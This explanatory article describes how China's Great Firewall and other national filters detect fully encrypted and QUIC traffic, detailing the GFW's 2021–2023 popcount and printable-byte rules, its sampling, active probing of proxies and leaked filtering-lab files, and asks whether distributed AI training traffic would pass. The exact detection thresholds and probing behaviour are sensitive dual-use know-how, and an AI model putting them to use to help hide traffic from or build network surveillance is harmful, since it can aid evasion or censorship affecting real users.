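# How national firewalls detect fully encrypted and high-volume traffic, and whether distributed AI training would escape them

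## What a national filter can see in encrypted traffic

A government uses a national internet filter to inspect traffic on its country's networks and block or slow some of it. The largest is China's Great Firewall (GFW); Iran and Russia run their own. Early filters compared addresses, domain names and keywords with lists. Encryption now hides most content from filters, and people who want to visit blocked sites often encrypt their traffic for that reason. Filters now have to act on traffic they cannot read, so they examine what encryption leaves exposed.

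Distributed AI training adds another kind of unreadable traffic. Developers usually train a large AI model in one data centre, but they can also split the work among separate sites connected by ordinary network links. These sites exchange model updates repeatedly throughout training. Researchers have studied national filters mainly using web traffic and censorship-evasion tools, so whether such large, sustained flows would pass has to be inferred from how the filters work.

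What a national filter can see depends on where it sits. A filter at an international gateway controls what passes between a country and the rest of the internet but misses traffic between users inside the country, as Hall, Aaron and colleagues note in *A Survey of Worldwide Censorship Techniques*, an Internet Research Task Force document. A filter inside an internet provider's network can cover both. The GFW works mainly at China's border, and Iran filters at the gateway that carries its international traffic. Russia's filtering devices, the TSPU, are controlled by the regulator Roskomnadzor but sit inside the providers' own networks. Two training sites in China could therefore exchange data without crossing the border filter, but traffic between two sites in Russia might still pass through a TSPU device.

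### Packets, flows and handshakes

Data crosses the internet in packets, most no larger than about 1,500 bytes. Each packet has headers and a payload, which holds the data. The headers give the addresses of the sender and receiver and a port number for each. The port number identifies which program on a machine should get the packet. The packets that two machines exchange in one connection, between the same two addresses and ports, make up a flow.

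Most flows use the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), which delivers bytes complete and in order. The machine that opens the connection, the client, sends a short packet marked SYN. The server answers with SYN-ACK, and the client confirms with ACK. This exchange, the TCP handshake, normally carries no data. Researchers on filtering use "first packet" to mean the first packet in which the client sends data after the handshake.

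The User Datagram Protocol (UDP) has no handshake and doesn't guarantee that packets will arrive or stay in order. Video calls use it, and so does QUIC, the protocol beneath the newest version of HTTP. To identify which side started a UDP exchange, a filter has to record which side sent the first packet.

TLS (Transport Layer Security), the standard encryption of the web, adds its own handshake, which is partly readable. The client opens with a message called the Client Hello, which lists the TLS versions, ciphers and extensions it supports. The message usually also contains the server name, the domain the client wants to reach, because one address may host many sites. Filters read this name and cut connections to forbidden domains. Hall and colleagues list China, Iran, Egypt, Turkey and South Korea among the countries that do this widely, and the French network engineer Bortzmeyer describes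 the same practice in Russia. QUIC encrypts its Client Hello, but an observer can derive the keys from a value in the packet itself.

The other fields of the handshake can reveal which software is in use. *Network Traffic Obfuscation and Automated Internet Censorship* (Dixon, Ristenpart and Shrimpton, 2016) describes how China recognised the anonymity network Tor by the unusual set of ciphers its clients offered. Iran identified Tor servers by their certificates, which expired much sooner than those of commercial sites. TLS 1.3, the current version, encrypts the certificate, but a filter can still compare the ciphers and other fields in the Client Hello.

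In *TLS Encrypted Client Hello*, a March 2026 standard, Rescorla, Oku and colleagues specify how a client can encrypt the real server name and show only the name of the company that hosts the site. They note that the server's address or an unencrypted domain lookup can still reveal the destination. A government can also block every connection that uses the extension. China did this in 2020 with an earlier scheme for encrypting the server name, blocking innocuous connections too.

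### Proxies and fully encrypted traffic

A proxy is a machine that forwards traffic on a user's behalf. The user connects to the proxy, and the proxy connects to the blocked site, so a filter between the user and the proxy finds only the proxy's address in the packets. A virtual private network (VPN) usually does this for all of a device's traffic. Both are tunnels, connections that carry other connections inside them.

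Proxies are a large business in China. *Understanding the "Airport" Censorship Circumvention Ecosystem in China* (Habib, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,667 people who regularly bypass the GFW and found that 55% used commercial proxy subscriptions. The team recruited through channels devoted to circumvention, so the figure describes keen users. The sellers' customers connect to a machine inside China, which passes the traffic to one abroad, reportedly over leased private lines. This layout is consistent with a filter at the border.

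A tunnel hides the destination, but a filter may still detect the tunnel itself. Most encryption protocols begin with readable headers that identify the protocol, so a filter can block the whole protocol. Designers of circumvention tools responded by removing these headers, which produces fully encrypted traffic, where every byte looks random from the first packet on. Wu, Sippe and colleagues, in *How the Great Firewall of China Detects and Blocks Fully Encrypted Traffic*, trace the design to a modified version of the remote-login program OpenSSH in 2009. Shadowsocks, a widely used proxy protocol, follows this design, as do VMess, from the V2Ray project, and obfs4, which Tor uses. The client already has the server's password or key, so the two sides don't need a readable handshake.

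The idea was that a filter would have no fixed pattern to match, and that any rule broad enough to catch such traffic would catch ordinary traffic too. But even TLS opens with orderly fields, so a first packet that looks random throughout is unusual, and the GFW began using this trait to test first packets in November 2021. The design also assumes that the filter lets through whatever it does not recognise. Under allowlisting, only recognised protocols or destinations pass, and Dixon and colleagues conclude that random-looking traffic fails there because it resembles no real protocol.

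Fully encrypted traffic has uses apart from evading censorship. Fenske and Johnson (2024) argue in *Bytes to Schlep?* that hiding a protocol's version and length fields protects privacy and security in general, and they regard full encryption as the natural end point of a trend that TLS and QUIC already follow. They also found that, although nearly all the tools they examined produced bytes that looked random, each still had its own minimum message size, and many closed the connection in a characteristic way when someone tampered with the data.

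### What stays visible

The internet's standards community uses the term "wire image" for everything that an outsider on the path can observe. *The Wire Image of a Network Protocol* (Trammell and Kuehlewind, 2019) defines it as the sequence of packets that each participant sends, together with their contents, the time of each observation and the observer's position. Encryption scrambles only the contents, which leaves eight observable features for a single flow.

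| Feature | What an observer can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Addresses | Which machines communicate, and often which company hosts them and in which country |
| Ports | A hint of the service, such as 443 for encrypted web traffic; programs can use other ports |
| First bytes | The protocol and perhaps the server name, or else that the bytes look random |
| Packet sizes | The rough type of content, since text and video fill packets differently |
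| Timing | Bursts, pauses and regular rhythms |
| Direction | Which side sends more, and when the sides take turns |
| Duration | Whether the connection lasts seconds, hours or days |
| Volume | How many bytes pass in total and per second |

An observer can usually draw on more than one packet or feature. Trammell and Kuehlewind point out that observers combine the packets of a whole conversation with other traffic, such as the domain lookups that precede a connection, and with what they know about the machines at each end. "Shallow" packet inspection examines only addresses and ports. Deep packet inspection (DPI) also examines the payload and can include sizes and timing. It takes more computing power, which is one reason filters often work in stages, running a quick test on every flow and analyzing a few more closely.

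Software can disguise the size and timing of packets by padding or delaying them, though this uses more bandwidth and slows the traffic. Total volume is harder to hide, because packets cannot be smaller than the information they carry. If two training sites must exchange ten gigabytes that they cannot compress further, at least ten gigabytes will cross the network, whatever protocol or tunnel carries them. A filter can count those bytes without decrypting them.

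### Studying a filter from outside

Researchers outside the agencies that run these filters have no access to the software, so they send chosen traffic through a filter and compare what goes in with what comes out.

Wu and colleagues studied the GFW's test for fully encrypted traffic using machines rented from cloud companies in Beijing and San Francisco. A program in Beijing completed a TCP handshake with a server in San Francisco, sent a payload the researchers had composed, and closed the connection. Both machines recorded every packet, so the researchers could see which packets left Beijing but never reached San Francisco. By varying one property of the payload at a time, they could work out which property triggered the loss.

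Packets also get lost for reasons unrelated to blocking, and the GFW blocked only about 26% of the connections that met its criteria. The researchers therefore sent each payload up to 25 times. With a 26.3% chance of blocking per connection, a payload that the GFW targeted would get through all 25 attempts only about once in 2,000 trials. After blocking a connection, the GFW dropped everything from the same client to the same server port for up to three minutes, so the researchers recorded a block only when five further connections, one second apart, all failed.

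Such experiments can miss a rule that nobody thought to test. As a check, the team collected 442,928 different opening byte sequences from real campus traffic that their inferred rules would block, and sent them through the GFW with random data attached. The GFW exempted only one from blocking. This is good evidence for the rules in 2022 on the path from Beijing data centres to one American host, but weaker evidence for other places and dates. In a later talk under the same title, Wu said this form of blocking ended on 15 March 2023.

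### Why rare targets defeat good tests

A test can be accurate and still be wrong about most of the connections it flags. Suppose 10 million connections cross a filter and 1,000 of them are proxy connections. A test with a 1% false positive rate catches all 1,000, but it also flags 1% of the 9,999,000 ordinary connections, or 99,990. Only about 1% of the 100,990 flagged connections are proxy connections. An operator who blocked them all would cut off roughly a hundred ordinary connections for every proxy connection.

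In general, if *b* is the share of proxies in all traffic (the base rate), *t* the share of proxies that the test catches and *f* the false positive rate, then

share of flagged connections that are proxies = *bt* / (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

If one in 10,000 connections is a proxy, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01% for half of the flagged connections to be proxies.

Measurements support this arithmetic. *On Precisely Detecting Censorship Circumvention in Real-World Networks* (Wails, Sullivan and colleagues, 2024) tested a leading method for detecting Tor's disguised traffic on data from a university network. When half of the flows were circumvention traffic, 97% of the method's flags were correct. When the share fell to 0.1%, which the team still considered generous, only 3% were. Wu and colleagues ran their inferred GFW rules over 1.7 billion connections on a campus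 in Colorado, where they expected little or no circumvention traffic, and the rules would have blocked about 0.6%. In the example above, that rate would produce some 60,000 false alarms for 1,000 proxies.

An operator can respond by testing less traffic, as the GFW did when it confined its test to certain address ranges of popular hosting companies, where proxies are more common. An operator can also judge servers instead of single flows. Users return to the same proxy many times, so evidence accumulates. If a test wrongly flags 1% of an ordinary server's flows at random, the chance that it flags three given flows is one in a million. Real errors are less random, because an unusual program trips the same test each time. In the Colorado data, one six-byte opening accounted for 5% of all the connections that the rules would have blocked. Even so, by pooling at most 38 flows per server, Wails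 and colleagues found every circumvention server in their data with no false positives. A low base rate therefore hinders detection of a steadily used server much less than detection of a single connection.

### Blocked, slowed or identified

*A Survey of Internet Censorship and its Measurement* (Wendzel, Volpert and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between preventing access to a target, limiting communication with it (which some researchers call soft blocking), and monitoring. The same distinction applies to training traffic, and each outcome needs different evidence.

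A filter blocks a flow by stopping its packets from arriving. It throttles a flow by capping its speed, adding delay or discarding some of its packets while the connection stays up. The operator can do either without knowing what the flow contains. Iran has cut connections simply because its filter did not recognise the protocol, and Russia has slowed and capped others. Throttling can seriously affect distributed training, because in simple schemes, at each synchronisation, when the sites exchange model updates, every site waits for the slowest link to deliver its share.

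Identification means concluding that a flow carries data from training an AI model and not, say, a backup or a video archive. An observer can identify a flow without slowing it or otherwise interfering with it. Training runs between distant sites are far rarer than proxies, so a general test for them would mostly flag other traffic, unless it relied on a feature that hardly any ordinary flow shares. The obvious candidates are volume, duration and a regular rhythm of synchronisation. Whether they are distinctive enough depends on how much data the sites send and how often.

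## Testing the first packet for randomness

In May 2019 the GFW began to pick out possible Shadowsocks servers by the length of a connection's first packet and its entropy, a measure of how random the bytes look. It then connected to those servers itself to check. Developers changed how their servers respond to such checks, and from September 2020 the main tools worked again. On 6 November 2021 users in China reported that their Shadowsocks and VMess servers had stopped working. Two days later a developer of Outline, another proxy tool, saw a sudden drop in use from China. By 14 November Anonymous, Bock and colleagues had confirmed that the GFW could now block random-looking connections in real time, from the traffic alone.

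Wu and colleagues spent the next six months working out the rule. The GFW had a short list of features that mark a first packet as ordinary, and it blocked a connection when the packet had none of them. It had no description of fully encrypted traffic itself.

### The five exemptions

A byte holds eight bits and can take 256 values. Of these, 95 stand for printable characters, meaning the letters, digits, punctuation marks and space of plain English text. Three of the five exemptions depend on such characters. Another uses the packet's popcount (its number of 1-bits) divided by its length in bytes.

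| Exemption | The GFW let the connection pass if | Ordinary traffic that benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Popcount | The average was 3.4 or less, or 4.6 or more, 1-bits per byte | Packets with many zero bytes, such as domain lookups over TCP |
| Printable opening | The first six bytes were all printable | Remote login (SSH), mail (SMTP), file transfer (FTP) |
| Mostly printable | More than half of all bytes were printable | Messages made up largely of text |
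| Printable run | More than 20 printable bytes stood in a row | Binary messages with a stretch of text inside |
| Known protocol | The opening bytes matched TLS or HTTP | The web |

Most web traffic would pass even without the last rule. Chrome's Client Hello at the time averaged only 1.56 1-bits per byte, because much of the message is zero padding, and many HTTP requests open with six readable characters. Wu and colleagues suggest that the GFW recognised TLS and HTTP explicitly to save work, since checking the first few bytes clears most connections before the filter has to count anything. They could not determine the order of the rules or exclude further exemptions for protocols they had not tested.

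### How the researchers found each rule

The team found the popcount rule by repeatedly sending 256 payloads through the GFW, each made of one byte value repeated 100 times. The GFW blocked 40 of the payloads, and the byte values in all 40 had exactly four 1-bits out of eight.

This suggested that the filter was averaging over the packet, so the researchers tested mixed bytes. Payloads that repeated a byte with seven 1-bits passed, as did those that repeated a byte with one, but the GFW blocked the connection when the two bytes alternated, for an average of four. To find the cut-offs, the researchers built 401 strings of 50 bytes, containing from 0 to 400 1-bits in shuffled order. Strings with an average of 3.4 or fewer 1-bits per byte, or 4.6 or more, passed. The GFW blocked all those in between except one, at 4.26.

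The exception and a gap in the first experiment led to the discovery of the rules on printable characters. Of the 70 byte values with exactly four 1-bits, only 40 had triggered blocking. The other 30 were all printable characters, as were more than half of the bytes in the exceptional string.

To separate the three printable rules from one another and from the popcount rule, the team composed payloads almost entirely from bytes with four 1-bits, some printable and some not:

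- For the opening, they put a growing number of printable bytes in front of unprintable random data. Five were not enough, and six were.
- For the overall share, they kept 25 printable bytes, scattered so as to avoid long runs, and added unprintable ones. The GFW passed the payload as long as it was shorter than 50 bytes and blocked it from 50 bytes on, when the printable bytes made up exactly half.
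- For the run, they placed a block of printable bytes inside a 100-byte payload. The GFW blocked a run of 20 and passed a run of 21.

The GFW did not exempt Chinese text, and it blocked every string of 6 to 36 Chinese characters that Wu and colleagues sent in two common encodings. They suggest this may be because such text seldom appears in a first packet or is too much trouble to parse.

To test the protocol rule for TLS, the researchers sent packets made of one byte, the two bytes that state the version in a TLS message, and 97 random bytes. They tried all 256 values of the first byte, and only two passed. One marks a handshake message, such as the Client Hello. The other marks encrypted application data, which never comes first in a normal TLS connection. It can come first when software splits a single TLS connection over several network paths, so that one of the paths carries only data.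 The researchers missed this second value at first, and learned of it from the one first packet replayed from campus traffic that the GFW unexpectedly let through. For HTTP, the GFW looked for one of four request words (GET, PUT, POST or HEAD) followed by a space. In both cases it checked only these opening bytes, not whether the rest of the packet fitted the protocol.

The researchers reran the experiments on 16 February 2023, and every rule still held.

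### Why counting bits works on so little data

In random data each bit is 1 with probability ½, independently of the others. The number of 1-bits in one byte therefore has a mean of 4 and a variance of 8 × ½ × ½ = 2. If we average over a packet of *n* bytes, the mean stays at 4 and the variance shrinks to 2/*n*, which gives

standard deviation of popcount per byte = √(2/*n*).

The GFW blocked packets that averaged between 3.4 and 4.6 set bits per byte, which is within 0.6 of the mean for random data. For a random 50-byte packet, the standard deviation of the average is √(2/50) = 0.2, so the limits are three standard deviations from the mean and about 0.3% of such packets fall outside them. For 200 bytes, the standard deviation is 0.1, the limits are six standard deviations from the mean, and about two packets in a billion fall outside.

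| Packet length | Standard deviation | Random packets that fall outside the band |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bytes | 0.45 | 22% |
| 25 bytes | 0.28 | 4% |
| 50 bytes | 0.20 | 0.3% |
| 100 bytes | 0.14 | 0.003% |
| 200 bytes | 0.10 | 0.0000002% |

The test is weak on very short packets but nearly conclusive on those longer than a few dozen bytes. A first packet can hold well over a thousand bytes.

The other exemptions also let some random packets through by chance. A random byte is printable with probability 95/256, or about 37%, so the first six are all printable in 0.26% of random packets of any length. More than half the bytes are printable in about 2% of random 50-byte packets, but in only about 0.01% of 200-byte ones. Long printable runs and accidental TLS or HTTP openings are too rare to matter. Together, the rules miss just under 3% of random packets at 50 bytes and about 0.3% at 200.

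Academic work on detecting such traffic had mostly used another measure, Shannon entropy. Wu and colleagues cite a 2015 study that applied it to the first packet, and a 2017 tool that applied it to the first three. Shannon entropy describes how evenly the byte values are spread:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the share of the packet's bytes that have the value *i*. It reaches its maximum of 8 bits per byte only when all 256 values occur equally often, and a short packet doesn't have room for that. A packet of *n* bytes contains at most *n* different values, so its measured entropy cannot exceed log₂ *n*. For 50 bytes the ceiling is 5.6 bits, and perfectly random data falls a little short of it because a few values repeat by chance. A detector that waited for something close to 8 would never flag a 50-byte packet. It would need a different threshold for every length, and at short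 lengths some structured messages would score as high as random ones.

A packet containing the byte values 0 to 49 in order has the highest Shannon entropy that 50 bytes allow, because no value repeats, but it is not random. Its popcount averages 2.7 per byte, and the GFW would have let it pass. A payload of one byte value repeated 100 times has a Shannon entropy of zero. The GFW blocked 40 such payloads, so Shannon entropy cannot be the measure behind those blocks.

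Popcount also takes less computation than Shannon entropy. Modern processors can count the 1-bits in eight bytes with one instruction, whereas entropy requires a tally of up to 256 values and a logarithm for each. But popcount can't detect patterns that balance ones and zeros. Compressed files also average close to four 1-bits per byte, so they avoid being flagged only if readable text or bytes with an uneven mix of ones and zeros precede them in the first packet.

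### Which connections the GFW tested

The rules covered only a small part of China's international traffic, and the GFW applied them only to TCP. Random data in a UDP packet did not trigger blocking, and UDP packets still got through even to a server port that the GFW was blocking for TCP. As a result, Shadowsocks users could make video calls through a proxy that would not load ordinary websites.

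The GFW blocked a connection only when the machine in China both opened it and sent the random data. The team found this by running four versions of the experiment between the same two machines, varying which side opened the connection and which side sent the data.

The GFW tested only the first data packet and did not combine it with later ones. When the client sent a single printable byte, waited a second, and then sent 200 random bytes, the connection survived in all 25 trials. Blocking required a complete TCP handshake, and clients that waited five minutes after the handshake before sending random data were still blocked. The port number made no difference.

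The GFW did not apply the test to most foreign addresses. In May 2022 the team scanned a tenth of the internet's IPv4 addresses for machines that accept web connections and found 7 million. Nine rented machines in Beijing then repeatedly sent each one the same 50 random bytes. As a control, they also sent 50 zero bytes, which never trigger the GFW, to rule out servers that were refusing the connections themselves. Of the 5.5 million addresses with a clear result, 109,489 (2%) were affected.

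The affected addresses were clustered. Among 538 networks with enough results to compare, only seven had more than 30% of their addresses affected. Within the affected networks, blocks of about 4,000 neighbouring addresses were nearly always either entirely affected or not affected at all. Alibaba's American network and the hosting company Constant were heavily affected, and Amazon, DigitalOcean and Linode were affected in part. All of these companies rent servers to individuals who might run a proxy. The GFW left Akamai and Cloudflare alone, which mostly deliver other companies' websites. In 2022, then, whether the GFW blocked a fully encrypted connection out of China depended first on its destination, and connections to most destinations would have passed no matter how random they looked.

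### One connection in four

The GFW blocked only some of the connections that failed the test, even to affected addresses. Wu and colleagues counted how many random payloads each of the 109,489 addresses received before blocking began. The counts followed a geometric distribution, as expected if each connection has the same independent chance of being blocked, here 26.3%.

If each connection passes with probability 0.737, *k* connections all pass with probability 0.737ᵏ, which is about 5% for ten connections. On average, a client makes roughly three successful connections (0.737/0.263) before one is blocked.

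The GFW then blocked everything the client sent over TCP to that server port for the next two or three minutes, while packets from the server still arrived. Retrying did not restart the timer, so the client could reconnect once the block expired, with the same chance of being blocked again. Someone browsing the web through a proxy opens many connections a minute, so they would repeatedly get a few seconds of service followed by up to three minutes without any. This made the proxy practically unusable, even though the GFW let through three of every four connections that met its criteria.

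If a program opens one connection and keeps it open for days, the rule tests that connection only once, at the outset, with a 26% chance of blocking it. The program loses this advantage if it also opens other connections to the same server port, because any one of them can trigger a block that stalls them all, including the established one.

Wu and colleagues conjecture that the GFW may have sampled connections to reduce computation and to harm fewer ordinary connections. Some evidence points to limited resources. When the team triggered blocks on 500 ports of one server at once, about 40% of the blocks lasted only 10 seconds, which suggests that the GFW could maintain only a limited number at a time.

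### What the rules would do to ordinary traffic

The 0.6% of connections that the rules would have blocked on the Colorado campus came to 9.7 million between July and September 2022. For privacy, the team recorded only each connection's destination port and first six bytes. Those six bytes are enough to show that nearly all of them were false alarms.

Six random bytes can take about 280 trillion values, so if all 9.7 million connections had been fully encrypted, we would expect hardly any two of them to share an opening. There were only 442,928 different openings, so at least 95% of the connections repeated an earlier opening. The ten most common openings covered about an eighth of the connections. Wu and colleagues could not identify many of the protocols behind them, but a fixed opening is a sign of a readable header, even if the protocol is obscure.

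Most of the other 99.4% passed because they matched the TLS rule, which covered 89% of all connections, according to the slides that Wu and colleagues presented. That figure reflects the mix of web traffic as much as the GFW's design. On a network that carries mainly web traffic, exempting TLS removes most of the work and most of the risk of error, and a flow that uses neither TLS nor readable text stands out.

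The 0.6% also overstates the harm the GFW did, because the simulation left out the sampling and the restriction to certain addresses. Sampling alone would cut the share of connections that trigger a block to about 0.16%. The estimate is still uncertain because traffic on an American campus may differ from traffic crossing China's border. A Chinese company with its own binary protocol and a server at an affected hosting firm would have triggered the rule far more often than a student in Colorado.

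### The halt in March 2023

Developers of circumvention tools adapted within weeks of learning the rules. Wu and colleagues shared a first countermeasure with a group of them on 13 January 2022, and three projects had added it by the next day. Others followed during the year. The tools changed their first packets so that the GFW would treat them as ordinary. The researchers considered this a stopgap that a censor could defeat fairly easily with a stricter rule. The GFW did not introduce one, and the adapted tools reportedly still worked in February 2023.

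In an appendix dated 20 April 2023, Wu and colleagues state that the GFW was still blocking random data on 7 March 2023 but had stopped by 15 March. To confirm this, they ran a second scan of the 142,827 addresses that they had marked as affected by August 2022, again sending 50 random bytes and, as a control, 50 zero bytes. Only about 6,000 addresses still looked affected, and the team expected further tests to show that these were network failures. The scan is much stronger evidence that the blocking had stopped than a single working connection would be, because it covered every address the rule was known to affect.

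Nobody outside the Chinese agencies knows why the blocking ended. The researchers' slides show that it began two days before a meeting of the Communist Party's Central Committee in November 2021 and ended two days after the close of the parliamentary session that gave Xi Jinping a third term as president. The GFW has tightened around such events before, but sixteen months is long for a temporary security measure. Alternatively, the rule may no longer have been useful enough to justify the ordinary traffic it blocked. By early 2023 the popular tools no longer triggered it, while ordinary programs with unusual protocols still did. The slides also show that a separate wave of blocking, aimed at proxies that run over TLS, began in October 2022. TLS was exempt from the randomness test, so the GFW was plausibly targeting the proxies that users had switched to.

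### QUIC and the turn to UDP

The randomness test had left UDP alone, and UDP was the next target. As Zohaib, Zao and colleagues, in *Exposing and Circumventing SNI-based QUIC Censorship of the Great Firewall of China*, established, the GFW has blocked QUIC connections to particular websites since 7 April 2024. It finds the server name by decrypting QUIC's opening packet, which it now does on a national scale, in these steps:

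1. It looks at the first packet of a UDP flow and ignores the packet if the sender's port number is not higher than the receiver's. Clients normally use high port numbers and servers low ones, so this removes most traffic from servers.
2. If the packet is a QUIC opening packet of version 1, the GFW derives the key, decrypts the contents and reads the server name.
3. If the name is on a blocklist, the GFW drops all UDP packets from that client to that server address and port for 180 seconds.

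In traffic measured at an American university, the port check would let the filter skip 70% of all UDP packets and still catch 92% of QUIC opening packets. Of nearly 7 million domain names tested between October 2024 and January 2025, 58,207 were blocked over QUIC at some point.

The system blocks less reliably when traffic is heavy. It worked best in the early morning and worst during the day, when Chinese networks are busy. Zohaib and colleagues suspected that decryption was the bottleneck and tested this by sending large numbers of QUIC opening packets past the GFW. As the rate rose, more connections to forbidden sites got through. Random UDP packets of the same length had no such effect, which suggests that the system discards them before trying to decrypt them.

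For traffic that looks random, the important difference from the earlier rule is that the QUIC filter acts on a name it has read and lets through data it can't parse. The researchers also opened UDP flows with ten random bytes, and the firewall did not block them. Ten bytes is a weak test, because more than a fifth of random packets that short would have fallen outside the earlier rule's popcount band anyway, but the result agrees with what Wu and colleagues saw over UDP in 2022.

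A second team, from Paderborn University, noticed the QUIC filter in January 2025. UPB SysSec's *China Extended its SNI Censorship to QUIC* likewise describes a limited list of names and inconsistent triggering. It also says Russia's TSPU devices could read server names from QUIC earlier, whereas Zohaib and colleagues believed China was the first country to do so. At first, connections into and out of China could both trigger the block. That ended on 30 September 2024 for most of the machines in the study. A poster by Zohaib and colleagues reports that two-way blocking stopped on 13 March 2025, some weeks after they had warned China's computer emergency centre that outsiders could abuse it. Since then the QUIC filter has acted on connections that start inside the country, as the randomness test did before it.

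The GFW can also block traffic without inspecting its contents. For 74 minutes on the night of 20 August 2025, it broke every connection on TCP port 443, the standard port for encrypted web traffic, by forging packets that caused both ends to disconnect. *Analysis of the GFW's Unconditional Port 443 Block on August 20, 2025* (Wu, 2025) found that other common ports, including 22, 80 and 8443, were unaffected. Wu's research group, GFW Report, noted on its Telegram channel (2025) that the equipment responsible did not match known GFW devices. It may have been new hardware or old hardware with a faulty configuration. During the block, a TLS connection on its usual port was worse off than a fully encrypted one on an unusual port.

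### Has the randomness test come back?

No published measurement shows that the GFW resumed its blocking of random TCP traffic after March 2023. The GFW Report channel, which announced the QUIC filter and the port 443 incident, did not report a resumption in 2025, and no title in the list of censorship papers from PETS (2026), a privacy technology symposium, mentions one. This is only moderate evidence that the blocking has not resumed, because researchers follow up on what users complain about, and most users now have tools that would pass the old test. A revived rule that covered a few hosting companies could go unnoticed for some time, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of the 2023 scan.

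People close to the GFW appear to have kept working on the problem. On 11 September 2025 someone leaked 572 GiB of internal files from Geedge Networks, a company that builds filtering systems, and MESA Lab, a research group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences (Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues, 2026, *Geedge Cases*). Wu, in *Geedge & MESA Leak*, calls the two a core technical force behind the GFW. The files include a MESA Lab researcher's program with a function described as a "randomlooking check". According to Lantern, the developer of a circumvention tool, it packages a set of statistical tests that the American standards institute NIST publishes for checking random number generators. The researcher had tried it on recorded WeChat calls and Telegram traffic.

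The simplest NIST test compares the number of ones and zeros, which is the same as the popcount test. Others look for long runs of ones, repeated templates or periodic patterns, and these would catch many of the sequences that fool a popcount. Some tests need far more data than a first packet holds. The linear complexity test, for instance, needs about a million bits, or 125,000 bytes. A filter that used the full set would have to record much of the flow before deciding, so it would suit analysis of a few selected flows better than screening of all traffic. The files Lantern cites show a lab tool with switches for each test and a handful of trial runs. Lantern describes the program as a classifier in production, but the files don't establish whether any device at the border uses it.

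Lantern (2026) summarises a second leaked document, a MESA Lab student's report that describes the GFW as detecting Shadowsocks by the length and entropy of the first packet. Although it comes from inside the lab, the report appears to be a survey of published research, and its description closely matches what outside academics had already found, so it adds little independent evidence.

Reports from users are mixed. The newsletter netaskari reports that plain Shadowsocks and three common VPN protocols are no longer really usable in China, and that the GFW occasionally cuts or slows even government-approved corporate VPNs. When Habib and colleagues tried eight well-known tools from Beijing in August 2025, five did not work at all, including Psiphon and the Tor app Orbot. They recorded only whether each tool worked, so the GFW may have disabled some of them by means other than the randomness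 test, such as blocking their servers' addresses.

In the same study, however, fully encrypted protocols dominate the commercial market. Of the proxy nodes that the researchers accessed through subscriptions to 35 services, 55% used Shadowsocks and 30% used VMess. These figures provide almost no evidence about the GFW, because 92% of the machines that customers connect to are in mainland China, so the Shadowsocks connection ends before the border.

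The proxies' speeds fit the reported use of leased lines to cross the border. In April 2025, Habib and colleagues downloaded a 50-megabyte file from abroad every hour for a week. Direct connections from Beijing had a median speed of 64 megabits per second, which fell to 7 in the slowest hour. Through the proxies, the median was 132, and 72 in the slowest hour. Congestion at the border can therefore hinder large transfers as much as the filter does, and a leased line avoids both.

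*Behind the Great Firewall* (Batke and Edelson, 2026) describes how Beijing has made VPNs harder for average users to obtain in recent years. In April 2026, according to Lantern's (2026) summary of a Chinese blog, China Telecom ordered its Guangdong branch to clean up cross-border leased lines used for circumvention, and many proxy services lost their connections. The blog, which is a single source and partly hearsay, attributes the outages to official notices and disconnected lines rather than to a change in how the GFW inspects packets. A carrier can disconnect such lines using its customer records, whether or not the traffic is encrypted.

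## Probing the suspected server

The randomness test blocked connections on suspicion alone. The GFW also has an older method, active probing, for checking whether a suspected server is a proxy. When a connection looks like proxy traffic, the GFW opens its own connection to the same server and records how the server responds.

Probing reduces false alarms. Few ordinary servers react to a probe the way a proxy does, so the censor can block those that do with little harm to other traffic. Testing passing traffic first keeps down the number of probes, since a censor could hardly probe the server behind every connection that crosses the border. *How China Detects and Blocks Shadowsocks* (Alice, Bob and colleagues, 2020) is the main study of the method. In a talk on it, Alice and colleagues describe the traffic test as a guess and the probe as a confirmation.

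The most informative reaction is a reply. If the prober starts a Tor handshake and the server completes it, the server runs Tor. If the server sends back a web page or a TLS error message, it probably runs something else. Even if the server sends no data, the prober can sometimes recognise it by how the connection ends. When a program closes a TCP connection, its operating system normally sends a packet marked FIN. If the program has left received data unread, Linux sends a reset (RST) instead, which ends the connection abruptly. The server may also stay silent and keep the connection open until one side times out. Which of these happens, and after how many bytes or seconds, depends on the server software.

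### Probing before Shadowsocks

*Examining How the Great Firewall Discovers Hidden Circumvention Servers* (Ensafi, Fifield and colleagues, 2015) dates the start of the study of probing in China to late 2011, though Wendzel and colleagues mention reports of it from 2010. The owner of an SSH server found strings of random bytes in its logs, sent from Chinese addresses after genuine logins from other Chinese addresses. In 2012 the researcher Wilde investigated why China was blocking Tor's unlisted entry servers, called bridges, minutes after someone in the country first used them. Once the GFW had recognised a Tor client, it connected to the bridge and tried to start a Tor session itself.

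Tor's developers responded by wrapping its traffic in another layer of encryption. The first version, obfs2, sent its key at the start of the connection, so an observer could decrypt the opening bytes. Its successor, obfs3, used a key exchange that an observer could not break just by listening. But anyone could connect to an obfs3 server and complete the exchange, so a censor could roughly test for random-looking traffic and then identify the server with one probe. The next version, obfs4, answers only clients that prove they know a secret, which users receive along with the server's address. Shadowsocks uses a shared password for the same purpose. Researchers call such protocols probe-resistant.

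Ensafi and colleagues made a single Tor bridge in France look like about 600 bridges by accepting connections on that many ports, then connected to each port from China. The median delay before a probe arrived was 552 milliseconds, whereas Wilde had seen probes arrive in rounds 15 minutes apart. About 12 hours later the GFW probed the same ports again, presumably to check whether the bridges were still running.

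The researchers collected 16,083 addresses that had sent probes. In one server's logs, 95% of them appeared only once, so a list of known probers would have been of little use to proxy operators. When the researchers scanned some of the addresses, none responded at first, but hours later many appeared to belong to ordinary home computers. Even so, connections from these scattered addresses had TCP counters that followed common patterns, which indicates that a few central systems were sending the probes.

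The GFW did not always block the protocols it probed for. Between December 2014 and February 2015, ordinary Tor connections succeeded 12% of the time from China's education network and 2% from China Unicom. Connections using obfs2 or obfs3 succeeded 86% to 98% of the time, although the GFW could probe for both.

### Servers set up as bait

Alice and colleagues set up their own Shadowsocks servers abroad and connected to them from China from September 2019 to January 2020. Five servers were in a British data centre, and each had one client in a Beijing data centre that kept fetching web pages through the proxy. Another server, at an American university, ran Outline, and its client browsed censored websites from a home connection in China.

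The researchers also rented a control machine in the British data centre but never connected to it. It received no probes, which suggests that the GFW was reacting to connections rather than searching the internet for proxies.

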